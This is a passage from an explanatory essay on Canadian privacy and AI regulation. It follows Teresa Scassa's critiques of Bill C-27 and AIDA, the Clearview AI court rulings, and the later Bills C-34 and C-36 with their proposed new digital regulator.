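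A human rights approach also better explains newer rights that have little to do with secrecy. One is the right to an explanation of an automated decision, which Scassa describes as a protection against bias and injustice. The CPPA's version, in section 63, covered decisions with a significant impact. If a lender's software rejected a loan application, the applicant could have asked what type of personal information it used, where the information came from, and what the main factors in the decision were. But the CPPA gave the applicant no express right to ask an employee to reverse the decision.

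Scassa looks at two Canadian models. The first, Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms, protects privacy alongside equality and dignity, and binds businesses as well as government. The second, Senator Sheila Finestone's failed Privacy Charter bill of 2001, would have required anyone who interfered with privacy without consent to show that the interference served an important objective linked to the public good or to another human right, and that no less intrusive means would do. Section 12 of the CPPA also contained a proportionality test, but it accepted a company's "legitimate business needs" as a factor. The grocery chain could probably have shown a business need for its model, but it would have had much more trouble showing that the public good required it.

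Scassa proposed adding a preamble or rewriting the purpose section rather than reviving the 2001 bill. The Privacy Commissioner of the day had warned that the bill would create a second complaints system beside the existing privacy statutes, and a separate rights law would be hard to fit around PIPEDA because PIPEDA rests on the federal trade power. Scassa conceded that her proposals "may seem like cosmetic changes" but expected them to guide interpretation. They are a modest remedy for the problems she describes. They might help a regulator reject a weak claim of legitimate interest, but they would not shorten a privacy policy or give a community a way to complain about profiling. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, wanted at least one collective right in the statute itself. It called for Indigenous groups to have sovereignty over their data, according to Tech Newsday's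 *Proposed privacy law lets personal data be ‘exploited’ by Canadian firms*.

### The 2023 amendment

The preamble of the bill as tabled referred to privacy "interests". Samra reports for the law firm Gowling WLG that the Privacy Commissioner's first recommendation was to call privacy a fundamental right. Scassa told the committee that she generally supported his proposals. In October 2023 the government released amendments that called privacy a fundamental right in the preamble and in section 5, the purpose section, the same two places Scassa's chapter had suggested.

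The new section 5 still referred to organizations' need to use personal information. Rick Perkins, a Conservative MP, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2023) that this made the need equal to the fundamental right to privacy. Mark Schaan, a government official, answered that organizations could not meet their needs at the expense of the right, and Perkins replied that the amendment did not contain those words. Perkins was correct about the text, but a court might well have given more weight to the right because Parliament had called only the right fundamental.

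The amendment therefore formally addressed Scassa's argument but kept the balancing she had criticised. Geist and McPhail also wanted the fundamental right included in section 12, under which the Commissioner would decide whether a particular use was appropriate. The government amended section 12 to require companies to consider "all relevant factors", but did not mention the right there.

Business lawyers thought even this went too far. In *Canada's federal privacy reform*, a note for Dentons, Thompson and Rees-Jones (2023) objected that companies could not know in advance which factors the Commissioner would find relevant. They also disliked the requirement, already in the bill, that the "manner" of using data be appropriate. They warned that a company with a proper purpose for training an AI model could still break the law because of how it did so, which, for anyone worried about AI, was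 a good reason to keep the word.

### The case against stricter rules

Schwanen thought Canada needed a new privacy law and supported the CPPA. He opposed making the bill stricter because he expected that to raise costs and reduce growth "at no discernible improvement" in privacy. He agreed with much of Scassa's account of the problem, including that people cannot foresee what will happen to their data. But he drew on the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove's warning that rules meant to protect people from their own choices can become paternalistic.

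He first objected that no statute defines privacy, so calling it a fundamental right would encourage the Commissioner to expand it without weighing the drawbacks. He also wrote that it was unclear what the change would achieve in practice, since courts already treat privacy as quasi-constitutional. These points conflict, because if courts already read privacy law this way, the new wording was unlikely to do much harm.

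Schwanen's second concern was compliance costs, especially for small firms, and he proposed simpler requirements for those that do not handle sensitive data. He did not estimate what any of the critics' amendments would cost, so the claim about growth remains a prediction. His third concern was that federal and provincial rules would diverge. Colin Bennett, a political scientist who testified with Scassa, cited the same problem to argue for a stricter federal rule on sending data abroad. He said many businesses had to comply with Quebec's law anyway, so Ottawa might as well copy it.

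Schwanen quotes a post on Scassa's blog about collective harm, which calls talk of individual consent and control a "liberal fiction" if the law ignores the exploitation of groups. He replies that privacy law has limits, and that rules against harmful misrepresentation or hate speech should apply whether or not anyone used personal data. People could also use the CPPA's right to an explanation to discover discrimination, and then sue. That might work if the explanation includes an obviously suspect factor. But, as in the hiring example, one applicant's explanation would not reveal a bias that shows up only across many applicants.

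Schwanen would have passed the bill largely as it stood and left any weaknesses to the parliamentary review that section 129 required every five years. PIPEDA had a five-year review too, but Geist told the committee that the government had taken years to act on the first one and that no later review had been effective. He advised members to pass only rules they would be content to live with in 2035 or even 2040.

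## The death of AIDA and Canadian AI law since

Parliament never chose between Scassa's stricter version of the CPPA and the lighter one Schwanen defended. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the parliamentary session ended the same day, which killed Bill C-27. (The law firm McInnes Cooper (2025) dates the prorogation to 5 January, but Parliament's record gives the 6th.) The INDU committee was partway through its clause-by-clause review, according to Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform*, and the Senate had yet to consider the bill, according to *Bill C-27 awaits fate after Canada's prime minister resigns*, an article from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

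All three draft statutes lapsed. Fasken's *Prorogation’s Digital Impact* (2025) describes other digital bills that also stopped, including Bill C-26 on the security of telecommunications and other critical networks. PIPEDA stayed in force, so the Privacy Commissioner could still only make recommendations. The Liberals won the election that April under a new leader, Mark Carney, but have not reintroduced AIDA.

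### Why the bill was still unfinished

The government had nearly 31 months to pass the bill before the prorogation. The House took ten months to approve it in principle. The committee first met on the bill five months later, studied it for a year, and then did not meet on it again in the three months before the session ended.

Scassa attributes much of this to poor management. In *Clearview AI and Compliance with Canadian Privacy Laws*, she wrote that the privacy reforms were withering "after neglect and mismanagement in their journey through Parliament". In March 2026 she gave MPs another reason. AIDA had surprised industry, academics and civil society, and the government did not explain its approach until the companion document came out nine months later. By then, she said, misconceptions about the bill had made it very hard to move forward. The late amendments can't have helped, since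 witnesses who testified before the text arrived, including Scassa, had to comment on a bill that the minister had already promised to rewrite.

Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, go further and argue that the government's missed opportunities delayed AIDA so long that it died. The two McGill University geographers share Scassa's objections to the lack of consultation and to ISED's double role. They report that ISED held more than 300 invitation-only meetings about Bill C-27 after tabling it, only nine of them with members of civil society. This suggests that little of the "extensive constructive feedback" Champagne cited came from civil society. They also compare ISED with nuclear agencies that both promoted and regulated their industry, a combination that they think inevitably favours promotion.

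While Scassa mostly asks whether AIDA was sound as law, Brandusescu and Sieber are mainly concerned with who gains from AI. They doubt that an economic development department could write a law that spread the benefits beyond the AI industry. They fault AIDA for ignoring the industry's low-paid workers, such as content moderators abroad and gig workers in Canada, and want any future act to give those workers rights.

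The amended version of AIDA covered software that makes employment decisions, but not the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Labour law in Canada is mostly provincial, so the federal government would have had trouble regulating those conditions in an AI statute even if it had wanted to.

The causal claim is plausible but hard to test. Bill C-11 also died, although it contained no AI statute, so a privacy bill could fail in those years without AIDA attached. Objections to AIDA do not obviously account for the five months between the House vote and the committee's first meeting, but they probably account for some of the year that followed.

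### What existing law could do

While the bill stalled, Canadian courts were deciding how far the old privacy statutes applied to an AI company. In 2021 a joint investigation by the federal, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia privacy commissioners found that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had scraped sensitive personal information without consent and for purposes a reasonable person would not consider appropriate. The three provincial commissioners ordered it to stop offering its service in their provinces, make its best efforts to stop collecting residents' images, and delete those it held. The federal Commissioner, who cannot make such orders, chose not to ask the Federal Court for one.

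Clearview challenged all three. In December 2024 the British Columbia Supreme Court upheld that province's order. Clearview had argued that it was American, that pictures on the open web were "publicly available", and that it could not reliably tell which faces belonged to British Columbians. The judge was unsympathetic to the last argument because Clearview had created the difficulty itself by collecting images indiscriminately. The province's Court of Appeal dismissed Clearview's appeal on 18 February 2026, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Clearview AI breached BC privacy law, appeal court holds*. *In the Absence of Federal AI Laws, Privacy Regulators Lead the Way* (2025), a column in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, also uses the case as its example.

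Scassa explains in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation* that the Alberta judge accepted the commissioner's narrow reading of "publicly available" but found that the rule, read this way, violated freedom of expression. He worried that if companies needed consent for anything on the web outside a book, magazine or newspaper, search engines like Google would need consent to index it. He therefore struck out the words that listed those publications, leaving an exception for whatever people have intentionally made public. Clearview still lost, because Alberta's statute separately requires an appropriate purpose, and the judge agreed that building a mass facial recognition database was not one.

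The same reasoning might help developers of generative AI, who also scrape the web. When Scassa wrote, the four commissioners were still investigating OpenAI. She thought the Alberta judge might well accept scraping for training data, both as use of public information and as a reasonable purpose, and she considered a strict consent requirement "fundamentally impractical" for such tools. But she did not think the ruling solved the problem. People post photographs and gossip about others without their consent, and Canadian law does not require the privacy impact assessments that accompany mass collection in Europe. She preferred a legitimate-interest exception with such safeguards, which would require new legislation.

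The old law does reach AI companies, but slowly and unevenly. Clearview held about 3 billion images at the time of the investigation and, by Scassa's account, now has more than 50 billion. If the provincial orders survive, people in three provinces will have a right to deletion that other Canadians lack, but that right will still have to be enforced in the United States.

### Scassa's advice in March 2026

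On 9 March 2026 the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology opened a new study of AI, and Scassa testified on the first day. She told members it now seemed clear that nobody was going to revive AIDA. She also thought the bill had covered less than people remembered. Its oversight was mostly light, and the high-impact classes in the 2023 amendments mainly concerned decisions about people, although industrial systems can be dangerous too.

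Scassa said that Canada had a good deal of AI regulation, but in scattered and often voluntary forms. A KPMG survey had found that 92% of Canadians believed there was none. Privacy law applies to AI, and competition, human rights and financial regulators issue guidance on it, as do law societies. The federal government has a directive on automated decisions, a guide to generative AI, a list of suppliers committed to responsible AI, and a draft register of its own AI systems. It was also exploring how technical standards could help Canadian firms comply with the EU's AI Act.

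Scassa wanted this patchwork to have more force. She said voluntary guidance was fine in the early days, but that the public would come to expect oversight and some of the rules might have to become mandatory. Existing regulators might also need new powers and more money.

Scassa's most specific proposal was a national coordinating body. It would keep federal and provincial rules consistent, make them easier for small firms to find, and act as an ombuds office where people could raise concerns about AI in government or business. She also asked for a road map of the legal reforms still needed, which the consultation on the government's AI strategy had not included.

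Much of this follows from the proposals in her 2023 article, but she did not ask the committee for a general statute to replace AIDA.

The new body would have helped the woman rejected by the Winnipeg company's hiring software, since AIDA gave her nowhere to complain. Scassa did not say whether the body could order the company to do anything. If it could only pass complaints along, the woman's chances would depend on the human rights commission or privacy commissioner that received her complaint.

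Tyler Stevenson and Matthew da Mota make a similar case in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, written for CIGI, the think tank where Scassa is a senior fellow. They argue that the priority should shift from making new rules to coordinating existing ones, and they question whether AIDA was the right approach. Scassa leaves more room for new obligations. Asked whether regulation scares off investors, she answered that clear rules can help innovators, and that there are "some innovations we really need to get in the way of".

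Julien Billot, head of Scale AI, a federally funded organisation that helps companies adopt AI, also told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that industry needed a regulatory framework. But he thought industrial AI raised almost no regulatory issues, because it does things like counting eggs and planning pothole repairs. His examples also included the maintenance of Pratt & Whitney's aircraft engines, where a mistake could have serious consequences. That example seems to support Scassa's warning about industrial systems, and also her sectoral approach, since aviation already has a safety regulator.

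Scassa had less to offer on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Earlier that afternoon, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada had called for an immediate moratorium on the newest agents. When a Conservative MP asked Scassa how to regulate them, she called it "a really good question" but did not propose a rule. She said that risks are hard to see early and recalled that AIDA had not been ready for generative AI. Coordination makes existing duties easier to find and enforce, but someone still has to decide what agents must not do.

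Scassa's blog post *Canada's proposed AI Register* goes into more practical detail than five minutes of testimony allows. The government had released a draft list of 409 systems in November 2025 and asked for comments by the end of March. Scassa welcomed the register as a significant commitment. She suggested a searchable public site, links to each system's impact assessment, and data on whether the system reduces backlogs, replaces staff or generates complaints. She wanted an entry if a tribunal routinely uses AI to summarise evidence, but not every time an official uses it to translate an email. She accepted some secrecy for national security, but did not think police tools such as facial recognition should be kept secret by default.

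AIDA had exempted federal institutions altogether. The register would make their use of AI more visible, but publication does not give anyone a remedy.

### A strategy and two bills

After AIDA's death, McInnes Cooper thought a future government would inevitably try to regulate AI by statute, and the Carney government has done so piecemeal.

| Measure | Launched | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| "AI for All", the national AI strategy | 4 June 2026 | Government policy, with no general AI statute |
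| Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act | June 2026 | Before Parliament in late October 2026 |
| Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act | 15 June 2026 | Before Parliament in late October 2026 |
| Consultation on AI transparency | 23 July 2026 | Closed 23 September 2026 |

The government held a consultation in the autumn of 2025, before it wrote the strategy. At the March hearing, Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Bloc Québécois MP, listed criticisms Scassa had made of it: the consultation was too short, the advisory group lacked diversity, and people and bots could answer the online survey repeatedly. He asked whether the government should start again. She said no, because the matter was urgent, but she wanted the public conversation to continue and supported a special parliamentary committee on AI. Her position was softer than the one she took on AIDA, perhaps because a strategy is easier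 to revise than a statute.

Bill C-34 contains the government's main new rules for AI products. It combines regulation of online platforms, a social media ban for children under 16, rules for AI chatbots, and a new Digital Safety Commission to enforce them. Geist (2026) counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later. Scassa's complaint that AIDA was almost a "blank cheque" seems to apply here too, though this is an inference from her 2023 article, not her own verdict on C-34. However, C-34 at least names chatbots, while AIDA as tabled did not define which AI systems its main duties would cover. Geist's count also does not show how many of the 50 decisions matter as much as that missing definition did.

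Bill C-36 revives much of the CPPA, including order-making powers and large penalties, and recognises privacy as a fundamental right. Scassa had predicted in March that the next privacy bill would provide for explanations of automated decisions, and C-36 does. It also counts inferences about a person as personal information. In National Magazine's *Is the feds' digital privacy bill enlightened or uncertain?*, one of her objections concerns the legitimate-interest exception. The CPPA's version would have let companies collect or use information, and C-36 also lets them disclose it, which she calls "a game-changer".

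On Scassa's reading, the grocery chain with the loyalty cards could sell its customers' records to a company they have never dealt with, without their knowledge, if the chain judged that its interest outweighed the foreseeable harm to them. It would have to assess the privacy impact and describe in general terms how it uses the exception, but it would not have to disclose the particular sale. Scassa had wanted an exception of this kind for generative AI, with safeguards, but this one is wider than she had asked for.

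### Who would enforce privacy law

C-36 would also move oversight of private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner to the commission that C-34 creates, leaving the Commissioner with only the federal public sector. One of the commission's members would oversee investigations. The new body would enforce both online safety and privacy rules, according to The Canadian Press' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work* (2026). C-27 would have kept the Commissioner in charge of private-sector privacy and given him more power, so the INDU committee spent its year of hearings studying a different design.

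As an agent of Parliament, the Commissioner answers directly to both Houses and is independent of the government, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada’s New Privacy Regulator*. Scassa told National Magazine that the change would sacrifice independence, credibility, experience and networks. The commission would have five members, none of whom would need a background in privacy. Their five-year terms would be renewable, so a member who wanted another would have reason not to annoy the government. The loss of networks could matter in another case like Clearview's, because the four commissioners who investigated that company together had built up their cooperation over years.

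This is close to her earlier objection to AIDA's commissioner, who would have worked in the minister's own department. Unlike that commissioner, members of the new commission would at least have fixed terms and statutory powers. C-36's regulator would therefore be more independent than the one AIDA proposed, though still less independent than the one Canadians have now.

Chantal Bernier, a former interim Privacy Commissioner now at Dentons, is not worried about the transfer. She points out that the Competition Bureau and the broadcasting regulator work well without being agents of Parliament. She also thinks it makes sense for one body to handle overlapping problems, such as a deepfake made from someone's personal data. Both points are fair, but neither rules out that the Privacy Commissioner could have done the job with stronger powers. David Fraser, a privacy lawyer in Halifax, would have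 given the Commissioner those powers and made the new commission the appeal body. CIPPIC also finds the transfer troubling.

*Fix Bill C-36*, a campaign page from the digital rights group OpenMedia, points to section 77. This section would require the commission to consider certain factors before opening an investigation or taking enforcement action, including trade agreements and the importance of supporting economic growth, competition and innovation. OpenMedia concludes that the commission would come under pressure to overlook violations. The commission would only have to consider these factors, so it could still act, but a company's lawyers would have another ground for challenging it. OpenMedia expects the commission to answer to Evan Solomon, the AI minister, while Scassa thought the industry minister more likely. Either minister would also have an industry to promote, which was Scassa's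 complaint about AIDA.

In *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, Geist (2026) called the transfer the bill's most consequential feature and the new commission overloaded. In a second post the same week, Geist (2026) also objected to the timing, saying that C-36 modernises privacy law and then delays it. He expects the commission to take years to set up, so in his view the government is updating the law for "2030 or later" rather than for 2027. C-36 relies on a regulator that Parliament has yet to create through C-34, so a delay to one bill could hold up both. Scassa similarly feared that the government would pass AIDA and leave parts of it unused for years. When Geist (2026) reviewed the state of digital policy on 26 October, Parliament was still debating online safety, AI and privacy.

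ISED's transparency consultation comes closest to the order of events Scassa wanted in 2022, with questions first and a bill afterwards, though this comparison, too, is an inference from her criticism of AIDA. The government opened the consultation on 23 July and gave people two months to respond, mostly in summer, according to Law360 Canada's *Feds launch public consultation to strengthen AI transparency*. The law firm Miller Thomson (2026) told clients that it could lead to new disclosure duties, incident reporting and ways of tracking AI agents, through legislation, regulations or mandatory standards. AIDA already included the first two, in clauses 11 and 12.
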